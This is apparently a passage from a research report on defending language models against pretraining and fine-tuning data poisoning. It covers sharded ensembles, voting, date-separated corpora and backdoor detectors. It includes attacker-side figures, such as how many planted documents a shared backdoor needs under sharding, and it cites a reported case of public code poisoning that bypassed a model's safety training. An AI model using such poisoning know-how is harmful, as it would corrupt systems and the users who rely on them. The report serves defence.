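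A defender could choose s = 1, so that the guarantee depends only on the safest model. With four poisoned models and one clean one, the harmful answer would then appear 0.4 percent of the time, but the algorithm would give no answer 96 percent of the time. The missing answers would still be a useful warning, but that warning would disappear if the fifth model were poisoned too.

The method's experimental support is limited. Kalai and colleagues tested it with three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. With R = 4, the algorithm answered all 30 prompts and never returned an image with a hidden number. With so few prompts, the true unsafe rate could still be up to about 12 percent, and the poisoned source was deliberately simple. The researchers also warn that even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, in which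 case the algorithm would abstain too often to be useful. They don't claim that the assumption of s safe models will hold in practice.

Older voting defences against poisoning train each voter on only part of the data so that a few poisoned examples can't influence most of the votes, as Goldblum and colleagues explain.

### Comparing before release and comparing in use

The timing of the comparison also matters. Before release, a developer might run five models on a large set of test prompts and investigate wherever they differ. Supporters of N-version programming proposed a similar way to test safety-critical software. Testers would run two versions on a huge number of cases and treat the output as correct whenever the versions agreed, so they wouldn't have to work out the right answers.

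A test that compares the models' answers to ordinary prompts will almost never include an unknown trigger. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in ten million, a test with 100,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including it. The comparison would therefore probably miss the backdoor even if four of the five models were clean. Adding more models wouldn't help, because none of them would receive the trigger.

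Aviation software has a similar problem with rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. A developer who sees no joint failures in testing therefore can't conclude that there will be none in use.

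An implanted preference that needs no trigger is easier to elicit, since any question on the relevant subject might reveal it. Comparing the models' answers before release could expose the preference if some models lacked it. If they all had it, they would agree on those questions and the comparison would again find nothing.

Once the models are in use, the backdoor has no effect until the attacker or someone else sends the trigger. A single clean model could then expose the backdoor by giving a different answer, but only if the developer runs every model on every request and compares the results before the system acts. Comparing them after an agent has run the attacker's command would be too late to prevent it.

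The system also needs a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much, because the aircraft could still land safely using backup procedures. Swedish railway signals in the Gothenburg area turned red if two control programs disagreed. An AI agent could similarly refuse to run any command that the other models would not have chosen.

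Recording disagreements for later review would be much weaker than blocking disputed actions. Suppose the models receive a million requests, ten of which contain the trigger, and they disagree on 5 percent of ordinary requests. Even if a clean model disagrees on all ten triggered requests, those ten will be mixed in with about 50,000 ordinary disagreements. Blocking disputed actions would stop the attack without anyone finding those ten, but it would also block or delay 5 percent of normal work.

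### What redundancy can still catch

Requiring all the models to agree protects better than a majority vote when a backdoor doesn't always take hold. In the five-model example, if the corpus is poisoned, the chance that all five models have the backdoor is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774, so at least one model gives a different answer in about 23 percent of poisoned cases. Requiring unanimity lowers the overall chance that the planted answer gets through from about 1.0 percent under majority voting to 0.77 percent.

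Under this rule, adding models does help. The planted answer would get through 0.36 percent of the time with 20 models and 0.08 percent with 50. But larger ensembles also disagree more often on ordinary requests. If each model independently departs from the expected answer 2 percent of the time, at least one of five will do so on about 10 percent of requests, and at least one of 50 on about 64 percent.

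The benefit of comparing models depends heavily on how often a training run fails to pick up the backdoor. If 99.9 percent of runs picked it up, at least one of five models would give a different answer in only 0.5 percent of poisoned cases. Models can disagree more often when the planted behaviour is complicated. Hu and colleagues' largest agents all had the backdoor, but they produced the planted command on only about half of single tries.

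Redundancy works best against faults that enter each training run separately. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one such fault, an undetectable backdoor that a dishonest contractor plants through the random numbers used in training. Honest retraining from scratch on the same data removes that backdoor, even if nobody can find it.

Suppose five separate contractors each have an independent 1 percent chance of being dishonest, and the dishonest ones all plant the same response to the same trigger. The probability that a majority of the models have the backdoor is then about 0.00001. With a 1 percent chance of poison in a shared corpus, that probability was about 0.01, so the five-model vote is around 1,000 times less likely to fail when the backdoor has to enter each model separately.

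## Which differences between training sets prevent a shared backdoor?

A difference between training sets prevents a shared backdoor only if it leaves some models with no planted documents, or too few for the backdoor to form. Splitting one corpus into shards provably does this, but only when the attacker plants very few documents. Above that limit, the number of documents the attacker needs probably grows only in proportion to the number of shards. Using corpora from different sources, dates or languages can work better, if the developer doesn't later add the same text to the models' training sets.

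### One model per shard

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the standard method in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, using image classifiers. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any item into a number, assigns each training image to one of k shards. Their rule adds up the image's pixel values, divides the sum by k and takes the remainder. The developer trains one network on each shard, shows every new image to all k networks and returns the most common answer.

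An image's shard depends only on the image itself, so planting one image can't move any of the others. The planted image enters one shard, influences one network and changes at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up and cuts the lead by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer therefore can't change while the number of planted images is at most

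(n₁ − n₂ − b) / 2, rounded down,

where b is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't. Suppose 35 of 50 networks vote for "stop sign", 10 for "speed limit" and 5 for other signs. Twelve planted images could at worst make the vote 23 to 22, and a thirteenth could reverse it. Altering an existing image counts twice, because the altered image may leave one shard and enter another.

The table shows results on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions under which at least half of the test images are provably still classified correctly.

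| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are so easy to classify that a network trained on about 20 of them gets half the test images right, and the vote corrects most of the remaining errors. On the harder datasets, adding shards made the individual networks so much less accurate that the guarantee shrank too.

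The guarantee also requires that no network use anything computed from the whole dataset. Levine and Feizi corrected an earlier program that rescaled every image using constants taken from the full training set. Language-model developers have more of these shared computations to remove. They usually build the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, from a sample of the whole corpus and remove duplicates across the whole corpus, so one planted document could slightly affect every model in the ensemble.

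Models can safely share training data that the attacker can't change. In a variant for attackers who can change only labels, all the networks learn from the same unlabelled images, and only the labels are split among them. With the CIFAR-10 labels split into 1,000 shards, the vote was 89.0 percent accurate, and it stayed correct on half of the test images when 392 labels were changed.

### Refinements, and a possible limit

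Later methods have improved the guarantee modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several networks. A planted image then reaches more networks, but there are also more networks in total, and some of those it reaches may not have been voting for the leading answer anyway. The largest increase in the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer ranged from 3.05 to 4.77 percentage points across datasets. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every network chooses between the top two answers, which tends to widen the lead. The paper reports similar gains, in some cases with about a thirty-second of the training computation.

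Cleverer voting may not add much more protection. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. They proved this, up to a constant factor, for several simple classification problems. A task that takes 1,000 examples to learn could then tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned examples in a set of 50,000. Splitting the data and voting already comes within a constant factor of that proposed limit, so further improvement has to come from learners that need less data. By using better data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image), they doubled the guaranteed tolerance for poison on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs without losing accuracy.

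If the conjecture carries over to language models, it is discouraging, because N/n is close to one for the hardest tasks. Developers of the largest models use nearly all the good text they can get, since the models keep improving with more text. The ratio could be much larger for simple tasks that a small model can learn.

### Beyond the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that a single planted item can take over a network. Real backdoors usually need more, so sharding should protect against more planted items than the guarantee covers. Wang and Feizi (2023) measured this in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They planted either a large black patch or a single black pixel, with a false label, and counted how often the trigger produced that label in one try per image.

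| Trigger and number of planted images | One network | 3 shards | 16 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch, 64 | 85.2% | 82.2% | 56.7% |
| Large patch, 128 | 95.0% | 90.8% | 83.5% |
| Large patch, 384 | 98.3% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| One pixel, 1,281 | 67.4% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| One pixel, 3,843 | 80.9% | 75.0% | 2.1% |

With three shards, the one-pixel attack needed about three times as many planted images, since 3,843 did slightly more damage to the vote than 1,281 did to a single network. But with sixteen shards, the large patch needed only about twice as many. With 128 planted images, or about eight per shard, the vote still gave the planted answer 83.5 percent of the time. Networks trained on a sixteenth of the data apparently needed far fewer planted images to learn an obvious trigger, and once most of them had learned it, they outvoted the rest.

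Accuracy on clean images fell from 52.5 percent for one network to 35.9 percent with three shards and 18.3 percent with sixteen. On an easier test, which counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top 100, accuracy fell only from 97.0 percent to 83.2 percent with sixteen shards.

Wang and Feizi point out that sharding helps only if the attack depends on the number of planted items. An even split leaves the same percentage of poison in every shard, so an attack that depends on percentage would work as well as before. Planted preferences without a trigger seem to depend on their share of the text, so sharding may do little to stop them. In the earlier toy model, splitting the corpus with 100,000 clean documents about a company evenly into five shards raises the number of planted documents needed only from 10,167 to about 10,800.

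### Data from separate owners

Sometimes the data are already divided, as when several hospitals want a joint model without showing one another their records. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) has each owner train a model on its own data, discards models that do badly on a pooled set of test examples, and lets the rest vote under encryption. The guarantee then depends on the number of dishonest owners, because each controls one vote however many poisoned examples its data contain.

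In the simplest test, 20 data owners had pictures of the digits 1 and 7, and each poisoned owner added 100 images with a trigger. When the owners pooled their data to train one model, the attack succeeded 100 percent of the time with just one poisoned owner. When each owner trained a separate model and the models voted, the success rate stayed at 0 percent with up to nine poisoned owners. In a test on pictures of clothing with ten owners, the vote resisted the backdoor with up to four poisoned owners.

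The owners lost little accuracy by starting from a shared pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, ten owners each retrained only the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet, and their vote was 62.8 percent accurate, compared with about 65 percent for training on pooled data. But Chaudhari and colleagues note that the protection then depends on nobody having tampered with the shared network. They also prove that the vote stays accurate with many poisoned owners, but only if the clean models make independent errors, a condition that language models don't meet.

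Web text has less clear owners, but a developer could treat each website as an owner by hashing its address instead of the text of each page. All of a site's pages would then go to one member, so poison confined to one site could affect only one vote. This would help much less against text that outsiders add to many sites, such as the comments Graf and colleagues studied.

### Sharding in language models

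In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied sharding to language models, but only in post-training. In one experiment, they split 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling software tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on each. The models chose the right tool by vote 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the agent call a different tool.

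The guarantee is almost the highest possible with 500 voting models, so nearly all of them must have agreed. They probably agreed partly because they all started from the same pretrained model, and any backdoor in its pretraining text would also have passed to all of them. Running the 500 models one after another on a single chip took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

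Longer answers are harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 shards and had the models vote on each token. Against one altered example, plain voting guaranteed the exact wording of only about the first six tokens. It could rule out a particular harmful answer for at least 20 tokens on average, because the models can word a safe reply in many ways without producing the harmful one.

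The next experiment tested real backdoors by poisoning 10 percent of the preference data. Across three models and four target subjects, the attack success rate was between 1 and 49 percent for a single model and below 6 percent for the vote. Each shard still had about 10 percent poison, so the improvement came either from having fewer poisoned examples per member or from outvoting a response that no member gave reliably, and the experiment can't separate the two. If each member had given the planted response most of the time, voting would have raised the attack success rate.

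### The arithmetic for pretraining

Nobody appears to have tried sharding in language-model pretraining, so this estimate rests on an untested assumption. It assumes that about 250 documents plant a simple backdoor regardless of corpus size, and that this also holds for each shard. With five shards, an attacker who can choose which shard each document goes into needs about 3 × 250 = 750 documents to control a majority of the models. If the documents spread evenly across the shards, the attacker needs about 5 × 250 = 1,250, which backdoors all five models.

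The last column of the table shows how sharding limits the defender's model size, assuming a total corpus of 10 trillion tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Shards | Planted documents, aimed at a majority | Planted documents, spread evenly | Parameters per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 500 billion |
| 5 | 750 | 1,250 | 100 billion |
| 50 | 6,500 | 12,500 | 10 billion |
| 500 | 62,750 | 125,000 | 1 billion |

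A developer who wants the attack to require 50 times as many planted documents has to accept ensemble members a fiftieth of the size. The mathematical guarantee is far weaker, because five models in full agreement are certain to withstand only two planted documents.

A developer can make it harder for an attacker to aim poisoned data at particular shards. Wang and Feizi's hash multiplies each pixel value by a random number and adds up the results, so an attacker who doesn't know the numbers can't predict the shard. Acting only when all five models agree has a similar effect, because even an attacker who can aim must then poison all five. But neither measure forces the attacker to use more than 1,250 documents.

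Sharding would probably stop a small attack. If an attacker planted 500 documents, a single model trained on the whole corpus would learn the backdoor, but each of five shards would get about 100, the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

The assumption of a constant threshold has some support, because a shard is just a small corpus, and the threshold held for Souly and colleagues' smallest corpora as well as their largest. But it is only approximately constant. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to planted gibberish or language switching changes with both model size and progress through training, and both would differ between a shard's model and one trained on everything. If shards behaved like the ImageNet photographs with the large patch, splitting the data into five shards would multiply the number of poisoned examples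 the attacker needs by much less than five.

### Corpora from different sources

A developer could instead train each member on a corpus from a different source, such as licensed books and journals for one and web text for another. The corpora would still share text that moves between sources, such as copied articles, long quotations and reference works that many sites republish. Removing duplicates within each corpus doesn't help, because one copy of the shared text remains in each. The developer would have to compare the corpora and give each matching passage to only one member.

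*FlexOlmo* (2025) builds a single language model from separately trained expert modules. Each owner's data is used to train a module without being shared, and these modules are combined with a general expert trained on public text. The combination improved on the public expert by 41 percent on average. Users can leave out any owner's module without retraining, so a poisoned module would be easy to remove once someone had found it. But a router sets how much each module contributes, instead of the modules voting on an answer. One poisoned module might therefore be enough to produce the backdoor behaviour if the router weights it heavily on triggered inputs. Poison in the public text would affect the general expert that every combination uses.

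Curating the same source differently for each model is cheaper but much less dependable. Poison can survive one set of filters and not another, as the Common Crawl comparison showed, but the developer can't know in advance which model's filters will remove it. Any document that passes both sets of filters remains in both corpora.

### Corpora from different dates

Poison planted this year can't be in text collected last year. Wang and Feizi's temporal aggregation method uses this by training each voter on data from a different period. Its guarantee covers attacks that began too recently or didn't last long enough to reach most of the voters.

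Several families of language models already come in dated versions, mostly so that economists can test forecasts with models that haven't seen the outcome. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists TiMaGPT, twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. Each version's training set covers everything available before its cutoff, so the later sets include the earlier ones. A page planted in 2012 could be in the training sets of nearly all the TiMaGPT models, while one planted in 2021 could be only in the last model's. Training sets from separate periods would be better for an ensemble that votes.

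Models trained only on historical text offer the most complete separation. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. No present-day attacker could have put a document into a 1912 newspaper, so such a model might serve as a clean reference.

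Modern text could still get in through a misdated scan or a recent introduction to an old book. Luo and colleagues filtered heavily for dates and built a test of 2,344 historical events, partly to check that the model doesn't know about events after its cutoff date. Such a test can reveal leaks of ordinary modern text, but probably not a few hundred planted documents that mention no events. Talkie's size and 260 billion training tokens match the largest configuration in which Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

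Post-training is the more likely route. According to Hugging Face's *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, a copy of the model card, the chat version learned to follow instructions partly through reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. If that judge was a modern model, its preferences could have passed into talkie even with no modern text in the corpus. Starting from a modern model is worse. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, points out that a modern model fine-tuned on old text has no real cutoff, because it keeps what it learned before. Such a model would also keep any backdoor it already had.

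### Different languages and shared teachers

If a Polish model and a Chinese model were trained from scratch, their training sets would have few original pages in common. Both sets could still contain translations of the same text, and English passages turn up in corpora of almost any language. A planted claim could survive translation much as it survives paraphrasing, while a meaningless trigger might survive only if the translator copied it unchanged. No study discussed here measured whether a backdoor crosses between corpora in different languages. To compare the two models' answers, the developer would also need a translation system, whose faults would affect every comparison.

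Synthetic data can undo any of these separations. Suppose a developer trains five members on clean, separate corpora, then adds text written by one teacher model that learned from the whole web. If the teacher is poisoned, all five members learn from its output. Draganov and colleagues found that ordinary prose written by one model can pass a preference to models from several other families, so using different model designs wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A triggered backdoor is less likely to spread this way if the teacher never sees the trigger while generating the text. The sharding guarantee fails in either case, because one planted document could influence the teacher and, through it, every vote. To keep the guarantee, each shard would need its own teacher, or a teacher trained only on trusted text.

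### The price of separation

Members trained on separate data are weaker and agree less, which makes an ensemble harder to use. If having less training data raises each of five members' rate of unexpected answers from 2 to 10 percent, and their errors remain independent, a unanimity rule would block about 41 percent of ordinary work instead of about 10 percent. Members trained on different kinds of text also word their answers differently, so consensus sampling would abstain more often, because it relies on the models giving similar probabilities to the same text.

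A developer can also split the data unequally. Under a unanimity rule, one clean member is enough to block the planted answer, so the main model could train on nearly the whole corpus while a smaller model trains on a separate, trusted one. In a related approach, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, combined a large model trained on uncurated data with a small benign one. They report that this reduced the effects of poisoning while largely preserving performance. For pretraining, an unequal split seems a better use of scarce clean text than five equal shards, since only one model has to be small.

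The small model's training data limits what it can catch. A model of 1912 English could flag gibberish as a strange reply to a question about gardening, but it couldn't determine whether an AI agent should download a particular script, and its outputs would differ from the main model's on almost any modern software. Checking an agent's commands would take a separate corpus of recent code from authors the developer trusts, which is much harder to assemble than a library of old books.

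## What can find a shared backdoor without comparing models?

Developers can look for a shared backdoor by checking the training corpus or by examining one model on its own. Several methods have found most of the backdoors in their tests, but researchers planted nearly all of those backdoors themselves, usually in fine-tuning. Few studies have measured how well these methods find an unknown backdoor learned in pretraining. A shared backdoor does give defenders one advantage, because they can immediately try a trigger found in one member of an ensemble on all the others.

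### Checks on the corpus

Banerjee and Aarne use "data auditing" to mean filters that detect poison, combined with records of which data a developer used and where the data came from. They consider it significantly underdeveloped, like the other defences they review.

Screening has missed some poison in published tests, but it can still make an attack harder. A backdoor seems to need a minimum number of planted documents. If a filter removed 90 percent of 250 planted documents, 25 would remain, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. Spot checks by hand are much less promising, because a random sample of 1 million documents from a corpus of 10 billion would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of including any of the 250.

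Records of origin don't detect poison by themselves, because a stranger's comment on a reputable site has the same address as the article above it. The records are most useful after someone has found a backdoor, when the developer can use them to trace the planted documents to their source and list every model trained on text from it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case where this tracing could have helped. A security researcher reportedly planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 trained on, which let users bypass the model's safety training. They cite an account that the researcher co-wrote, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

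A developer could also find out in advance which sources feed which corpora. It would put harmless marker documents, each with a unique string, on pages it controls and later search every corpus for the strings. If markers from one site appeared in the training text of all five members of an ensemble, poison on that site might reach all five too. Searching the corpora would be more reliable than prompting the models for the strings, because a model might not memorise a string that appeared only once in its training text.

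The BIG-bench canary string accidentally worked somewhat like such a marker, since models from three companies learned it. No study discussed here used markers to map shared exposure. Markers would also show only the route into a corpus, not whether poisoned text would take it, because a filter might treat a harmless page differently from a poisoned one.

### Recovering a trigger from a model's memory

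Language models memorise some of their training examples, and a poisoned model may repeat the poison if someone gets it to recite them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on this idea. It needs the model's weights but no training data, clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write freely under 510 different sampling settings.
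2. Collect the fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those fragments in front of ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the prompt, its response becomes more predictable, and the response differs from its usual one. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test whether any of the ten reliably changes what the model does.

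The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these by fine-tuning and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of those.

| Model | Backdoored models | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
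| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Downloaded models | 2 | 2 |

The trigger made the other six models write insecure code, and the scanner caught five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 21 percent.

The last step is less general than the first three. To recognise the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner had to run a program that looks for security flaws, so a defender would need a suitable test for each kind of behaviour. The scanner also targets fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context.

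The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poison, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the scanner on its own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Poison planted in pretraining data could be even harder to find, because the marker in the first step tends to bring out fine-tuning examples, which share its format, and a planted web page would not.

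### Trying one trigger on every model

Suppose three members of an ensemble share a backdoor, and the scanner's chances of finding it in them are 83, 83 and 67 percent, as for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the table. If its misses were independent, it would find the trigger in at least one member about 99 percent of the time. They probably aren't, since a trigger that one model rarely reproduces may be hard to extract from the others too. But the defender has to find the trigger in only one member, while voting works only if most members are clean.

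Testing the other members then takes only a few prompts. A developer that still has the corpus can also search it for the trigger, find the planted documents and use its records to identify other models at risk.

A recovered trigger is often only a fragment of the original, so it might not work on every member of the ensemble. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in the small Gemma model, while Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words different from the planted trigger could also cause the harmful behaviour, but a substitute that works on one model may fail on another with the same backdoor. The defender should therefore try the longest recovered text and several variations before concluding that a model is clean.

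The advantage is greatest when the members come from one pretrained model. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patronus* that fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the trigger. They search the pretrained model for triggers, then block those triggers in users' inputs and train the model to ignore them. Across 15 pretrained language models, the search found at least 98.3 percent of the backdoors.

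Those backdoors were unusually conspicuous, though. Adding the trigger to a text barely changed a clean model's internal representation of it, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction). In a backdoored model, the similarity was 0.08. The attackers in this study controlled pretraining, so they could push triggered text towards representations they had chosen, which an attacker who only plants web pages can't do.

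### Testing whether a model has been poisoned at all

A defender usually doesn't know whether there is a backdoor to find. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors under this uncertainty, made by fine-tuning six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In its setup, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data or clean reference model.

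The simplest method, which was also the most successful, added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and type of trigger, and in the top three in 17.

This result overstates the method's effectiveness because the researchers had put the trigger in the pool and inserted each token where the trigger had appeared in training. The test already takes about 3.6 million responses per model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion two-token combinations, so the same search would be impractical for longer triggers. Three methods that searched for the trigger using the model's gradients never recovered it. They instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safety training without any backdoor.

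Some poisoned models were so easy to manipulate that the trigger hardly stood out from random tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger made the model comply with 97 percent of harmful requests, but half of the random tokens did so more than 53 percent of the time. In one Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such broad weakness is itself a warning sign. That seems right, but a poorly trained model could have the same weakness.

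They also measured how much each token weakened the link between the model's weights and its safe behaviour. Planted triggers weakened it more than most jailbreaks did, so this measure removed most of the false candidates. Another sign was a change of up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, but they measured it against a matching clean model, which their defender doesn't have.

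### What years of detection research achieved

TrojAI, a US programme whose final report was written by Reese and colleagues, began in 2020 and tested detectors on models that the detectors' developers hadn't seen. The two best approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but works best on small models when the defender has reference models to learn from. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it, takes much more computation but remained more effective as models grew.

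The most successful detector for language models, BAIT, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It starts a response with each token in the vocabulary and checks whether the model continues with the same text, at unusually high probability, whatever the prompt. AUROC, a common score for detectors, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 language models and scored 1 in TrojAI's language-model round.

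BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their models, with detection rates of 92 percent for Phi-4-mini, 77 percent for Llama and 43 percent for Qwen. They were comparing it with their own scanner, so they had an interest in the result, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a perfect score on one set of backdoors is weak evidence of how BAIT will do on another. BAIT also relies on the backdoor producing a fixed response, so it couldn't find an implanted preference that appears in many wordings.

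Some detectors also did worse on weaker backdoors. TrojAI's language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time. Four detectors scored perfectly, but when the evaluators later ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. Any such weakness matters for backdoors like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents, which didn't work on every try.

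Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the benefit on held-out models varied. So diverse detectors can help even when all the models under test share a fault. False alarms remained a problem, partly because clean models can have natural backdoors. Reese and colleagues also describe completely removing a known backdoor as an unsolved problem, and their tests didn't cover models with more than 7 billion parameters.

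### Internal features that recur across backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues reported in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026) that different backdoors use some of the same internal features. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored copy, then ranked the features by how much their activity differed between the two.

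In Qwen3-8B, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Some of these features also controlled backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to find them. One backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of reviews, and suppressing a single feature cut its success rate by 96 percent. Amplifying another feature produced the planted behaviour on 89 percent of prompts that had no trigger.

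The features were less useful for detection. The researchers trained a classifier on one backdoor and tested how well it told triggered prompts from clean ones on the others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the base model. If only one request in a million contained the trigger, almost every alarm from the classifier would be false. The features also failed on a backdoor that worked through a learned association between a year and a country. They only partly controlled another that the researchers edited into the weights.

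*LLM Forensics* (2026) found much sharper separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters whose triggers switch English text to French or German. Features in these models distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some did not control the language switch. Suppressing a feature that only responds to the trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers when they chose the features.

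No study here shows that a detector built on one language model works on another that was pretrained separately. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar effects in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, but used a separate autoencoder and list of features for each base model. They demonstrated transfer only between backdoors within the same base model. TrojAI's trained detectors often worked across different architectures, but many were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and adapting them from images to language took substantial work. The scanners that search for a trigger or response avoid this problem because they run a new search on each model.

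Haselhorst and colleagues' method needs a clean model, which can come from a different family than the suspect. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts near the trigger's subject tend to stand out, even when the trigger is unknown. In one Qwen model, the method's ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.78, where 1 is ideal and a random order scored 0.18. For a backdoor with a fixed string as its trigger, it scored only 0.40. Another member of the ensemble would be a poor reference, since it might also have the backdoor.

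### The missing test on pretraining

Most of these experiments made detection easier than it would be after an attack on a shared web corpus. In most ToxScreen models, poison made up 10 percent of the fine-tuning data, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. The number of poisoned examples could be similar in both, but a pretrained model has memorised far more ordinary text, so a scanner that samples memorised text would have much more to search through.

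Some methods also need a clean copy of the model. A developer who fine-tunes a model can compare it with the original, but the original isn't clean if the pretraining corpus was poisoned. The developer might get around this by planting a known, harmless backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, finding the features that backdoor uses, and watching for them in the suspect model. Nobody has tested whether this would reveal an unknown backdoor, and the developer would have to repeat it for each separately pretrained ensemble member.

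Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. Such an exercise could provide the missing measurements if one team planted backdoors during pretraining, at several doses and in several model designs. A second team would need to receive only the finished models, mixed with clean ones, and search them without being told what kind of behaviour to look for.
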